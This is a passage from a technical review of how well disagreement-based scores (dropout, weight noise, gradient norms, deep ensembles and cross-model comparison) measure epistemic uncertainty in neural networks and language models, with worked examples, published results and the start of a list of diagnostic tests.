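where X contains the training inputs, s² is the variance of the noise in the data, λ is the variance of the weights before any data arrive, and I is the identity matrix. XᵀX accumulates as examples arrive, so the covariance shrinks. If the task is to estimate one average and λ is large, the posterior variance is close to s²/n after n examples. The table compares its square root, for noise with a standard deviation of 1, with the spread that Verdoja and Kyrki's formula predicts.

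| Training examples | Posterior standard deviation | Dropout at p = 0.2 | Dropout at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 3,200 | 0.018 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

A dropout rate of 0.5 happens to give the right spread for 5 examples, and a rate of 0.2 for 20. With 3,200 examples, the spread is about 13 times too wide at 0.2 and 25 times too wide at 0.5. Choosing the rate is therefore a bit like assuming a particular number of examples.

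Because of the factor ȳ², a network of this kind that predicted room temperature would have a spread about 15 times wider in kelvins than in degrees Celsius, even after converting the kelvins back to Celsius. Verdoja and Kyrki also saw the spread grow with the value being predicted in a larger, non-linear network. When they gave the last layer a bias (a learned constant that dropout does not change) and trained on noisy data around a constant value, the spread disappeared because training had set the weights to zero and stored the answer in the bias. They suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when the outputs vary widely in size.

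### Learning the dropout rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept in *Concrete Dropout* that a fixed dropout rate is a problem. They write that a network with a fixed rate can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by making its weights smaller, which limits how well it can fit the data, and that the rate should fall towards zero as data accumulate. Before their paper, developers trained several networks with different rates and kept the one that best predicted held-out data. This takes a lot of computation for large models and is impractical for a system that keeps collecting data.

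The researchers learn the dropout rate p along with the weights. Training minimises the average loss on the data plus a penalty divided by the number of examples N. Part of the penalty is −K × H(p), where K is the number of units and H(p) is the entropy of the on/off switch, which is highest at p = 0.5. With few examples, this term pulls the rate towards 0.5. As N grows, the term has less effect and the loss on the data pushes the rate lower. An on/off switch gives no gradient, so during training the researchers replace it with a continuous random number that is usually close to 0 or 1.

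In a test on data from a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1, the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The spread labelled epistemic also narrowed.

So the spread now moves in the right direction, but it may still be the wrong size. If the weights stayed fixed, the fall in the dropout rate p would reduce p/(1 − p) from 1 to between 0.25 and 0.67. The posterior variance for a straight line falls about a thousandfold between 10 and 10,000 examples, so nearly all of that reduction would have to come from changes in the weights. Osband and colleagues similarly object that the method has no guarantee on how close it comes to exact inference. The entropy term also grows with the number of units, which pushes a larger network towards a higher dropout rate on the same data.

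Another limit is that the learned rate is the same for every input. A lower rate can narrow the spread overall, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular prediction needs a spread that is wide where data are missing and narrow elsewhere.

### A gap in the training data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, compared dropout with two other ways of estimating uncertainty. They took 15, 50 or 150 training points from a wavy curve, leaving out the stretch between −0.5 and 0.5, and added a little noise. They then fitted a Gaussian process, a small network whose posterior they sampled by a slower and more exact method than dropout, and a network with two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15.

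A good measure of missing knowledge should widen across the gap in the data. The spreads of the Gaussian process and the sampled posterior both widened there and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout variance stayed nearly constant over the entire range, and more noise in the data increased it by a similar amount everywhere. In a second test, the researchers trained a dropout network on 10,000 points around a hole in a two-dimensional surface. Its predictions inside the hole were poor, but its variance was no higher there than outside.

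The formula for a single layer suggests why the spread may not grow in a gap in the training data. The spread grows with the size of the contributions, which usually change gradually as the input crosses the gap. A lack of training points there does not in itself make the contributions larger.

Djupskås and colleagues then retrained the dropout network from different random starting weights. Each network had the same flat variance, but their average predictions differed more where data were scarce. Pooling the networks gave a band that widened in the gap, and training without dropout brought the band's shape even closer to that of the Bayesian models. Much of the useful information therefore came from comparing separately trained networks, as a deep ensemble does.

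The experiments used small networks on artificial curves, with one main dropout setting, and the researchers say that rejecting the method fully would take more experiments. Dropout variance may still pick out hard cases in a large image classifier. But a developer who assumes that the variance will increase on unfamiliar inputs is assuming something that did not happen in these experiments, which were simple enough to check.

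### Noise in the weights

Many large models were not trained with dropout, so switching off their units afterwards would disrupt them in ways that training never prepared them for. Developers can add a small amount of random noise to the weights instead. Let θ be the trained weights, δ the noise, and g the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each weight. For small noise,

f(θ + δ) ≈ f(θ) + Σ g_j δ_j

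If the noise on each weight is independent, with mean 0 and variance σ², then

Var(f) ≈ σ² Σ g_j² = σ²‖g‖²

The engineer chooses the noise scale σ, and doubling it doubles the standard deviation for every input, so a score of 0.3 is meaningless by itself. As long as the noise is small, changing σ multiplies every score by the same factor, because the scores are proportional to σ². The ranking of the inputs therefore stays the same, and only that ranking can carry information about what the model does not know.

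The ranking can be wrong too. For an arbitrary covariance C of the weights, the same approximation gives Var(f) ≈ gᵀCg. Adding weight noise is equivalent to assuming that C = σ²I, with every weight equally uncertain and independent of the others. Suppose a linear model has two weights, both with a variance of 1 before training, and the data has a noise variance of 1. All 99 training examples have the input (1, 0), so they give information only about the first weight. Its posterior variance is 1/100, and the second weight's is still 1. The prediction for another (1, 0) should therefore have a variance of 0.01, and the prediction for (0, 1) a variance of 1. But the gradient in a linear model is the input, and both inputs have length 1, so weight noise gives both predictions the same variance, σ², whatever value of σ is chosen.

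### Calculating the spread without sampling

The formula contains only σ and the gradient, so it can be evaluated without adding noise. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) compute ‖g‖² with one forward and one backward pass. They set σ to 1, since any other value would only rescale the scores, and report the result as epistemic uncertainty. For answers of several tokens, they use the gradient of the average token probability.

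Grünefeld and colleagues acknowledge that equal ("isotropic") uncertainty in all directions is a strong assumption, but argue that the alternatives may be worse. People who use a language model rarely have its training data, so they would have to estimate C from other text. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics and compared several choices of C with one based on the full training data. Assuming equal uncertainty ranked the test posts in nearly the same order as the full-data version, with a rank correlation of 0.979. Estimates of C from posts in a single subject area reached only 0.920 to 0.962, and each understated uncertainty most for posts on its own subject. They also argue that, in very large networks, the data constrain only a few directions, so most of the others stay about equally uncertain.

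On problems small enough for the posterior to be sampled properly, the rank correlation between the gradient score and the sampled posterior variance ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 for classification. On a non-linear curve-fitting problem it was 0.81, compared with 0.97 for a method that estimates C from the training data, so the assumption clearly did harm there. As the networks grew, the correlation dipped and then recovered to 0.87 at about a million parameters. The language models tested afterwards have at least a thousand times as many parameters.

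With those language models, the gradient score barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Its average AUROC over four models was 0.52 on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and 0.55 on TruthfulQA. Combining it with an estimate of the within-model term raised these to 0.61 and 0.63. Asking the models whether their answers were true gave 0.69 and 0.55. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that models with similar weights can agree on a factual error.

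The score can miss confident errors. Suppose a simple yes/no classifier gives "yes" a probability q. The gradient of q with respect to the weights is q(1 − q) times the input, so the score is q²(1 − q)²‖x‖². At q = 50% the factor q²(1 − q)² is 0.0625, and at q = 99% it is 0.000098. For inputs of the same length, the confident prediction therefore gets a score about 640 times lower, whether or not it is correct. Small weight noise has the same weakness, because the variance it produces is this score times σ².

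Because σ is unknown, scores also can't be compared between models. When the researchers trained a classifier to predict correctness from three models' scores, it performed at chance or worse on the fourth model. The method did, however, run 46 to 107 times as fast as the sampling methods they compared it with.

### Noise inside language models

Larger noise may reveal more than a gradient, because it can push a model from one answer to another. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) adds random amounts between 0 and α to the internal signals in roughly the top third of a language model's layers. The noise is drawn once per answer, so each answer comes from a slightly different network. The method generates ten answers at temperature 0.5 and calculates the entropy of the final results. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the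 noise raised the AUROC for Llama-2-7B from 0.716 to 0.761, while the accuracy of the majority answer stayed at about 24%.

In a test that varied both noise and temperature, adding noise improved the AUROC more than raising the temperature did, so the noise contributed something that output sampling did not. Without noise, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.8 improved the AUROC only from 0.716 to 0.724, and raising it to 1.0 added nothing more. With noise at temperature 0.8, the AUROC reached as much as 0.790. Across five models and three question sets, the gain from noise ranged from almost nothing (0.820 both with and without noise) to 0.067.

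Liu and colleagues call the added spread epistemic because they treat the noisy networks as stand-ins for draws from the posterior. Their choice of α is hard to reconcile with this interpretation. They tried six values from 0.01 to 0.11 and used validation data to choose one for each combination of model and question set. For Llama-2-7B they chose 0.07 on GSM8K, 0.03 on a set of common-sense questions and 0.09 on TriviaQA. A posterior over the weights depends on the training data, which were the same in all three cases, so its width should not change with the kind of question. In practice the difference may be minor, since most of the improvement remained when they used one value for all three sets with Llama-2-13B. The noise is also one-sided, so it shifts the signals upwards on average as well as spreading them.

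The models Liu and colleagues tested were two to three years old when they presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B date from 2023, and the first Gemma and Phi-3-mini from early 2024. A model that fails three quarters of school maths problems makes different mistakes from one that solves nearly all of them, so both the benefit and the best α could easily be different for newer models.

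### Noise in robot controllers

In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) applied weight noise to models that turn camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the cup", into robot movements. Their main model, π0.5, produces each short sequence of movements by gradually refining random starting noise. A developer can therefore vary the movements by changing the starting noise while keeping the weights fixed, or by disturbing the weights while keeping the starting noise fixed.

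Lee and Har do the latter. To each selected weight matrix they add

ΔW = (σ/√d) A Bᵀ

where d is the number of inputs to the layer, and A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers with 64 columns each. Using narrow matrices saves memory, because the software doesn't need a separate random number for every weight. The software compares the original network with four disturbed copies, each of which keeps its own noise throughout an attempt at the task. Only the original controls the robot. The score is the variance of the predicted movements, averaged over the five most recent predictions, and the highest value during the attempt counts.

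The researchers tested this on 6,000 simulated attempts in 12 suites of tasks, in which they moved the objects, changed their appearance or altered the surroundings. The average AUROC for detecting failures was 0.866 with weight noise and 0.814 with the variance of sampled movements, and weight noise did better in all 12 suites. This is the strongest evidence here that disturbing the weights can add useful information to output sampling.

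However, a different way of scoring the sampled movements closes most of the gap. Action Conditional Entropy divides the space around the robot into cells and calculates the entropy of the positions that its hand would reach in the samples. It beat weight noise in 6 of the 12 suites and averaged 0.843. Most of the remaining difference comes from one suite with moved objects, where the entropy score did worse than guessing (0.428) and weight noise did poorly (0.640). Over the other 11 suites, the entropy score averaged 0.880 and weight noise 0.886. How the researchers measured the spread therefore mattered nearly as much as whether they varied the weights.

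The best noise scale also varied widely. On a standard set of simulated tasks, π0.5 did best at σ = 0.6, and a second model, OpenVLA-OFT, did best at σ = 0.05. Lee and Har disturbed different parts of the two networks, which may explain some of the twelvefold difference. For a real robot arm picking up a green cup, they fine-tuned π0.5 and tried five values of σ. The AUROC was 0.720 at σ = 0.05, 0.750 at σ = 0.10 and 0.740 at σ = 0.15, but dropped to 0.655 at σ = 0.20 and 0.400 at σ = 0.30.

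If the small-noise formula held at every noise level, changing σ would multiply all the scores by the same factor and leave the AUROC unchanged. The drop to 0.400 suggests that large noise reorders the attempts, so that failures tend to get lower scores than successes. With 20 successes and 10 failures, the standard error of each AUROC is roughly 0.1, so the differences among the first three values are too small to interpret, but the fall to 0.400 is probably real. The best σ on the simulated tasks, 0.6, is twice the highest value tried on the real arm, so a developer who copied it to the arm would have had no reason to expect the detector to work.

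Lee and Har describe the method as training-free, and it doesn't retrain the robot's model. But they chose σ by its AUROC, which requires attempts labelled as successes or failures. This weakens one of the main attractions of an uncertainty score, that it should work before anyone has collected failures. They kept tuning separate from testing by choosing σ for the simulation on the unaltered tasks, and σ for the arm on green cups before testing on black ones. With the black cup, weight noise reached an AUROC of 0.862 and the variance of sampled movements reached 0.803. The best score, 0.948, came from a detector that doesn't use disagreement and instead compares the model's internal signals with those from successful attempts.

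### Altered inputs

A developer can also alter the inputs instead of the network. If she adds independent noise of variance s² to every input signal, the small-noise argument applies again, with the gradient taken with respect to the input. For the single layer, the three methods compare as follows.

| What varies | Variance of the output | With signals 1, 2, 2 and weights of 1 | With the signals doubled |
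|---|---|---|---|
| Units switched off | p/(1 − p) × Σ (w_i x_i)² | 9 p/(1 − p) | 36 p/(1 − p) |
| Weights | σ² × Σ x_i² | 9 σ² | 36 σ² |
| Input signals | s² × Σ w_i² | 3 s² | 3 s² |

None of the formulas contains the number of training examples. In this layer, input noise gives every input the same score, so the score cannot rank them. In a deeper network the gradient varies between inputs, so the score measures how sensitive the output is near each input. Input noise uses only one set of weights, so the between-model term is still 0.

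With images, developers usually crop, rotate or flip the picture, or adjust its brightness, and run the network on each version. This is called test-time augmentation, and it is most informative when the change should not affect the right answer. If a network finds a fracture in an X-ray but no longer finds it after a rotation of two degrees, at least one of the outputs is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since a network whose output did not depend on the image would give the same answer for every version. Some changes do affect the right answer. A crop may cut off the fracture, and a left-right flip puts the heart on the wrong side of the chest. The spread then partly measures how much the alteration damaged the image.

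Developers often train networks on rotated and cropped copies of images as well. This teaches a network to give the same output for every copy of an image, and it can then do so even for kinds of images it has never seen. A small spread may therefore mean only that the developers used the same alterations in training. Adding examples of a rare disease to the training data would shrink the spread only if they made the output less sensitive to rotation or cropping.

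For language models, the equivalent is to ask the same question in several wordings. At temperature 0, any difference between the answers comes from the wording, apart from small numerical differences between runs. At higher temperatures, random sampling also makes the answers differ, and a developer can separate the two effects with the subtraction that Walha and colleagues use for vague questions. Rewrites of a vague question may each have a different right answer, but a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning, so if the answers to paraphrases of a factual question contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

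When the input is altered by paraphrasing, the noise scale is how far the paraphrases stray from the original. If another language model writes them, its instructions and temperature determine that distance. Loose paraphrases may turn into different questions, while very close ones may change too little to reveal the model's uncertainty. Even good paraphrases will not reveal an error that the model repeats for every wording.

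## Comparing separately trained models

A deep ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, whereas dropout, weight noise and altered inputs all start from one trained network. The ensemble's networks share the same architecture and training data, but each has a different random seed, which sets its starting weights and the order of its training examples. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions, and its disagreement score is usually the between-model term.

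*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed the method as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods, and the method has since become the usual reference for epistemic uncertainty. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, cite earlier comparisons in which ensembles were well calibrated on familiar and unfamiliar inputs and good at detecting misclassified inputs. Ensembles appeal partly because each member is a complete solution that a developer could have deployed, unlike a network with random units switched off. Separately trained networks also diverged in the gap that Djupskås and colleagues created in the data, where the dropout variance stayed flat.

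However, models trained from different seeds are not necessarily draws from the posterior. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats ensembles as a strong baseline but notes that their disagreement comes from random training initialisations. Young argues that this disagreement depends on the training procedure and can be much higher or lower than the true epistemic uncertainty.

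### More data or different data

Young's argument starts with an example in which inputs come from two regions, A and B. All the training data come from A, where every label is a fair coin toss. In B the labels are either all "yes" or all "no", with equal probability. The model has to predict a label in B.

The total uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who knew the rule for B would have no uncertainty left, so the mutual information is 1 bit and the within-model term is 0. A single label from B would reveal the rule, but no number of labels from A would help, because they are coin tosses under either rule.

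Researchers commonly measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information and define it as the part that more training data would remove. Young quotes a much-cited 2017 definition, "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". In the example, no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition. Mutual information counts the whole bit of uncertainty as epistemic, but under the definition none of it is. It would then have to be aleatoric, but aleatoric uncertainty should remain even for someone who knows the true process, and in this case none does.

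One can avoid the contradiction by defining epistemic uncertainty as what *some* suitable evidence would remove. Young accepts this, but points out that one then has to state which evidence, because some epistemic uncertainty goes away with more data from the same source and some only with data from a different source. Young also argues that people do take the stricter definition literally in practice. Some active-learning systems respond to a high score by collecting more of the usual data, and researchers often validate a score by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows.

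Suppose a hospital trains a network only on adults' scans and gets a high score for a child's scan. The hospital cannot tell from the score whether to collect more scans or different ones, and more adult scans might not help. Recalibration would not help either. A 50% prediction in region B is already calibrated, because it comes true half the time over many problems like Young's.

In a noisier version, labels in B are "yes" either 90% or 10% of the time, like the two coins in the earlier examples. Young measures entropy in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.693 nats). The mutual information is 0.368 nats regardless of how many labels come from A. One label from B reduces it to 0.146 nats on average, and ten reduce it to at most 0.006.

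The contradiction is exact only if B is missing from the training data. If even a small share of the data comes from B, enough data will remove the uncertainty, though it may take a lot. If each of 1,000 examples has a 1 in 2,000 chance of coming from B, there is a 61% chance that none does.

More data can raise the between-model term. Suppose we want to predict the first of two independent fair coins. Knowing the second doesn't help, so the mutual information between them is 0. If we then learn only whether the coins match, knowing the second would reveal the first, and the mutual information becomes 1 bit. The total uncertainty about the first coin is 1 bit before and after, so the new data has only changed how the formula divides it. In a curve-fitting example, Young calculated a similar small rise, from 0.0115 nats with 2 training points to 0.0145 with 32, and used the effect to design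 a falsification test.

### How training can remove the disagreement

These examples concern the exact mutual information, which an ensemble has to estimate. Young's next theorem describes when the estimate collapses to zero.

The members are trained on a very large number of separate problems. In each one, a member is given a few labels from A and predicts a label from B. The rule is drawn anew for each problem and is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The labels from A contain no information about the rule, so always predicting 50% gives the lowest log loss. If training works well, every member reaches that prediction whatever its starting weights, and the disagreement disappears. Young proves this for ensembles of any size, whether disagreement is measured by variance or mutual information.

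In the experiment, Young trained ten ensembles of eight small networks each. Their average disagreement was 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.368. The early figure was not a much better estimate, because it mostly reflected the random starting weights. If an ensemble had sampled the posterior, half its members would have predicted 90% and half 10%, and its disagreement would have been about right.

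The fully trained members are not overconfident in this example. Their average prediction of 50% has an entropy of 0.693 nats, which is the correct total. This should split into 0.325 nats within the models and 0.368 between them, but nearly all of the ensemble's entropy falls in the within-model term. A user who looked only at disagreement would therefore conclude that there was no uncertainty left to reduce, even though the total entropy shows that the prediction is uncertain.

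This setup is more like a model that learns to predict from examples in its prompt than a classifier trained on one fixed dataset. It also requires training to get very close to the best possible prediction. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found no such collapse when they gave small character-level language models more training text. The spread between separately trained models changed little once they had seen 25 bytes of text per parameter. Those models were still some way from the best possible prediction, so the result is consistent with the theorem, but it suggests that ordinary amounts of training can leave plenty of disagreement.

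### How the starting weights set its size

Young's other theorem applies to the opposite situation, in which many different sets of weights fit the training data equally well. In a linear model with more weights than training examples and no noise in the labels, gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs cover. In all other directions, the weights keep their random starting values.

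If the starting weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance α², the variance of the ensemble's predictions for an input x is

Var = α² ‖P x‖²

where P x is the part of x that lies outside the directions covered by the training inputs. A Bayesian who believed before seeing any data that the weights had variance τ² would get τ² ‖P x‖². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². For example, suppose there are two weights and every training input is (1, 0), so that the data determine only the first weight.

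| New input | Variance in the ensemble | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | α² | τ² |
| (3, 4) | 16α² | 16τ² |

If τ is 1, starting weights with a standard deviation α of 0.1 make the ensemble's variance 100 times too small, and an α of 10 makes it 100 times too large. Young tested the formula with 60 weights, 20 training examples and 256 members, varying α from about 0.03 to 10. The formula's median error was 1.9%. The ensemble's variance matched the posterior variance only where α equaled τ.

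Young concludes that the true epistemic uncertainty appears in neither theorem's formula for disagreement. That is too strong for the linear model, because the factor ‖P x‖² is the same in both columns of the table. Changing α rescales every score but keeps the inputs in the correct order, whereas weight noise could not distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1). An ensemble can therefore still be useful for ranking inputs here, though a fixed threshold on its variance would be arbitrary.

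Many developers add a penalty on large weights during training, which in this case gradually pulls the second weight towards zero in every member. All the members then agree about (0, 1), although none has seen any data on it.

The paper is a single-author preprint. Its ensemble experiments confirm the formulas in the idealised settings for which Young derived them, but don't show how far a large image classifier departs from its posterior. Young acknowledges that practical ensembles lie between the two cases, because developers stop training early and choose the starting scale to make training work. The theorems show that models trained from different seeds can agree even when epistemic uncertainty is large, and that how much they disagree may depend on a setting unrelated to the evidence.

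### Random priors and resampled data

Osband and colleagues had already proposed a remedy, randomised prior functions, in 2018. Each ensemble member is the sum of two networks, one trainable and one whose random weights stay fixed. Training adjusts the trainable network until the sum fits the data. This cancels the fixed network's output where there are data, but elsewhere that output remains and makes the members disagree.

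In the example with two weights, a penalty now pulls only the trainable weight towards zero. The fixed weight does not change, so the variance for (0, 1) equals the variance of the distribution from which the developer drew the fixed weights. For linear models with normally distributed noise, the method produces exact draws from the posterior if the developer also adds suitable noise to the labels and sets the penalty correctly.

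Researchers still have to choose the scale of the random networks, but this choice is now an explicit assumption about how widely the true function might vary, and others can examine it. Osband and colleagues leave open which priors suit deep networks. Their method would probably not prevent the collapse in Young's first experiment either, because the training problems there include labels from B, so the trainable network could learn to cancel the random one.

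Another common remedy is the bootstrap. For each member, the developer samples with replacement from the original examples to make a new training set of the same size. On average this leaves out about 37% of the examples and repeats some of the others. Predictions therefore vary more between members when they depend on only a few examples. But resampling adds no new examples, so if all the original data come from region A, every resampled dataset does too.

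### How much of the disagreement comes from the seed

Jain and Bates use the bootstrap to defend deep ensembles. They show that, for a yes/no question and a large number n of training examples, the mutual information is approximately

I ≈ V / (2p(1 − p))

where p is the true probability of "yes" and V is the variance that the predicted probability would have across different training sets of size n. V shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A standard deviation of 5 percentage points gives 0.005 nats when p is 50% and 0.026 when p is 95%, so the same spread counts for about five times as much near certainty. They then prove that a bootstrap ensemble estimates this mutual information correctly as n grows.

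A bootstrap ensemble of neural networks varies both the data and the seed. Jain and Bates separate the two effects by training several networks with different seeds on each resampled dataset. The seed part is the disagreement between networks trained on the same dataset, averaged over the datasets. The resampling part is the disagreement between datasets after averaging over the seeds. The two parts add up to the full bootstrap estimate. An ordinary deep ensemble trains every network on the original data, so it measures only seed variation.

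They did this for two sets of everyday photographs (CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet), a set of skin-lesion images and a set of news articles. They gave examples random weights instead of leaving some out. The first two columns of numbers come from lines fitted to the scores for individual test cases, and the last column was calculated from them by division.

| Dataset | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Ensemble score ÷ seed part | Ensemble score as a share of the full estimate |
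|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 78% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 61% |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 54% |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 62% |

The ensembles' scores also ranked the test cases in nearly the same order as the seed part did, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of a correct estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

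The experiments support the claim that most of the disagreement comes from the seed. The case for calling the estimate "correct" is weaker. The proof assumes that one of the candidate models is the true process and that the data identify a single best set of parameters. If training found those parameters, the seed would make no difference and the whole estimate would be the resampling part. The theorem therefore justifies the resampling part, which a deep ensemble leaves out. Jain and Bates concede that the proof's assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. They also did not vary the scale of the starting weights, which would change the seed part according to Young's formula.

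They suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would. A larger ensemble averages out the effect of the seed, but it contains no new evidence. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) explains how the same disagreement can have two meanings. If a developer plans to deploy one member of the ensemble, disagreement measures the uncertainty about which member to trust. If she deploys the average of all the members, she no longer has to choose between them, and the disagreement becomes part of the combined model's entropy.

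### Ensembles of language models

Training a large language model several times is expensive, so most evidence on language-model ensembles comes from families of smaller open models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues start from the loss that remains above the lowest achievable value, and divide it as follows:

average excess loss of the members = spread + excess loss of the ensemble

The spread is how much the loss falls when the members' predictions are combined. The other term, the ensemble's excess loss, includes the errors that all the members share. In models ten times larger, the spread is 17% to 37% smaller, depending on the family, and the ensemble's excess loss is 32% to 53% smaller. Disagreement therefore shrinks as models grow but makes up a larger share of the individual models' excess loss. The size of this share is uncertain because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss for human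 text.

Ensembles whose members share part of their training take less compute but lose much of the spread. A developer can train one model part of the way, copy it, and continue training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Copies that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the spread of fully independent models, and copies that separate with a tenth of the training left lose an estimated 82%. Another method, LoRA, takes even less compute by freezing the shared model and training small add-on matrices for each member. It reduced the spread by a further factor of two to four compared with copies that separated at the same point. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried rewarding members for disagreeing, and the spread rose, but mostly because the individual members got worse.

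### Comparing models from different companies

A user can avoid training altogether by comparing models that already exist. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, do this with nothing but the models' written answers. Software scores the similarity in meaning of two answers, s, where 1 means identical. For the model under examination, they define three scores:

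AU = 1 − average s between two of its own answers

TU = 1 − average s between one of its answers and an answer from the comparison models

EU = TU − AU

They call these aleatoric, total and epistemic uncertainty. The table shows how the scores behave if s is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise.

| Model under examination | Comparison models | AU | TU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | Always X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
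| Always X | Always Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y equally often | X and Y equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| X 60%, Y 40% | Always X | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.08 |

The second row shows the repeated error that sampling from one model misses. EU can be negative, as in the last row, so it is not strictly an amount of missing knowledge. Adding EU to AU cancels the AU terms, so the total is how much the model's answers differ from the other models' answers.

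Hamidieh and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that choosing models from different companies worked better than more complicated approaches. The researchers tested ten tasks, including factual questions, school maths, translation and summaries, with 100 prompts each. To keep the amount of computation equal, they compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one model.

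Pooled over all models and tasks, the AUROC for finding wrong answers was 0.746 for TU and 0.707 for AU. TU did better in 42 of the 50 combinations of model and task. The average gain was largest (0.15) on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and small on school maths. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, wrong answers had clearly higher EU than right ones, so comparing models helped detect some errors that the model repeated consistently. Comparing a model with noisy copies of itself usually helped less.

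The method can penalise a model for being better than the others. On the summarising task, Qwen2.5 was right 48% of the time, and none of the other four exceeded 20%. Its EU had an AUROC of 0.31, meaning that its correct summaries tended to get higher EU scores than its wrong ones. On school maths, Llama 3.1 was the most accurate of the five, and using TU lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. The method works best when a question has one right answer and the models tend to get the same questions right.

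The researchers also tested two commercial models on short factual questions. TU raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are well behind those of late 2026.

### Errors that the models share

Companies train their models on much of the same internet text, so a misconception common in that text can appear in all the models. The models then agree on the wrong answer and EU is close to 0. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that shared training data can make their score too low.

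*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one public leaderboard and 60% on another. Both rates were at least about double what chance would produce. Agreement on wrong answers was higher among related models and among more accurate ones. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but comparing models may miss a larger share of them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also found, in an exploratory test, that errors made with high self-consistency recurred across providers more often than chance would explain.

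Shared errors need not come from shared gaps in knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 500 multiple-choice questions to 24 models and looked for groups of questions that the same models got right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. It depended on a single model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question.

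Ali then counted an answer as correct only if the model was right in all four arrangements of the options. Only a marginal pattern remained, and it came mostly from two pairs of near-identical models, one of them Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The test could have missed a weaker pattern, so it does not rule out shared gaps in knowledge. Hamidieh and colleagues had the models write out their answers, so a letter preference is less of a concern for their results. Anyone who applies the method to multiple-choice questions should shuffle the options and avoid treating closely related models as independent. Comparison with other models may still be useful. In an analysis that Ali chose after seeing the data, agreement with two larger models flagged Qwen2.5-7B's errors better than 100 of its own samples did.

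## Testing whether a disagreement score tracks missing knowledge

Most of the evidence for disagreement scores, including the comparisons between models from different companies, consists of AUROCs for finding wrong answers. A high AUROC shows that a score is useful, but a score can find errors without measuring missing knowledge. Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions. It knows the answers to 50, and the other 50 are about tosses of a coin it knows is fair, so it gets about 25 of those wrong. A score of 1 for every coin question and 0 for every other question has an AUROC of (50 + 12.5)/75 = 0.83, because each wrong answer scores higher than the 50 known answers and ties with the 25 correct guesses, and ties count as half. Declining to answer the coin questions would raise the model's accuracy from 75% to 100%, even though it has nothing left to learn about the coin.

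Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to tests in which a system abstains on uncertain inputs in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. They prefer to hand those inputs to a stronger model and count only the improvement. A stronger model also gets half of coin tosses wrong, so handing them over gains nothing on average. They say this method reduces the credit a score gets for detecting ambiguity but doesn't eliminate it.

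Another option is to test for ambiguity and unfamiliarity separately. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) describes the Dirty-MNIST benchmark, in which a network trains on clear and deliberately ambiguous handwritten digits. An aleatoric score should separate the ambiguous digits from the clear ones, and an epistemic score should separate pictures of clothing from both kinds of digit. But clothing looks nothing like a digit, so passing this test is weak evidence that a score detects less obvious gaps in knowledge. The seven tests below change one thing at a time to expose those gaps.

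### 1. Change the noise scale

An engineer can score the same few hundred inputs at four or five noise scales and calculate the rank correlation between the resulting orders. The test compares orders because the scores themselves usually grow with the noise. The engineer also needs to repeat one setting with new random numbers, because even identical settings give slightly different orders. If the order changes much more between settings than between repeats, then which inputs get flagged depends on the engineer's choice of noise scale. This probably happened with Lee and Har's robot arm at high weight noise.

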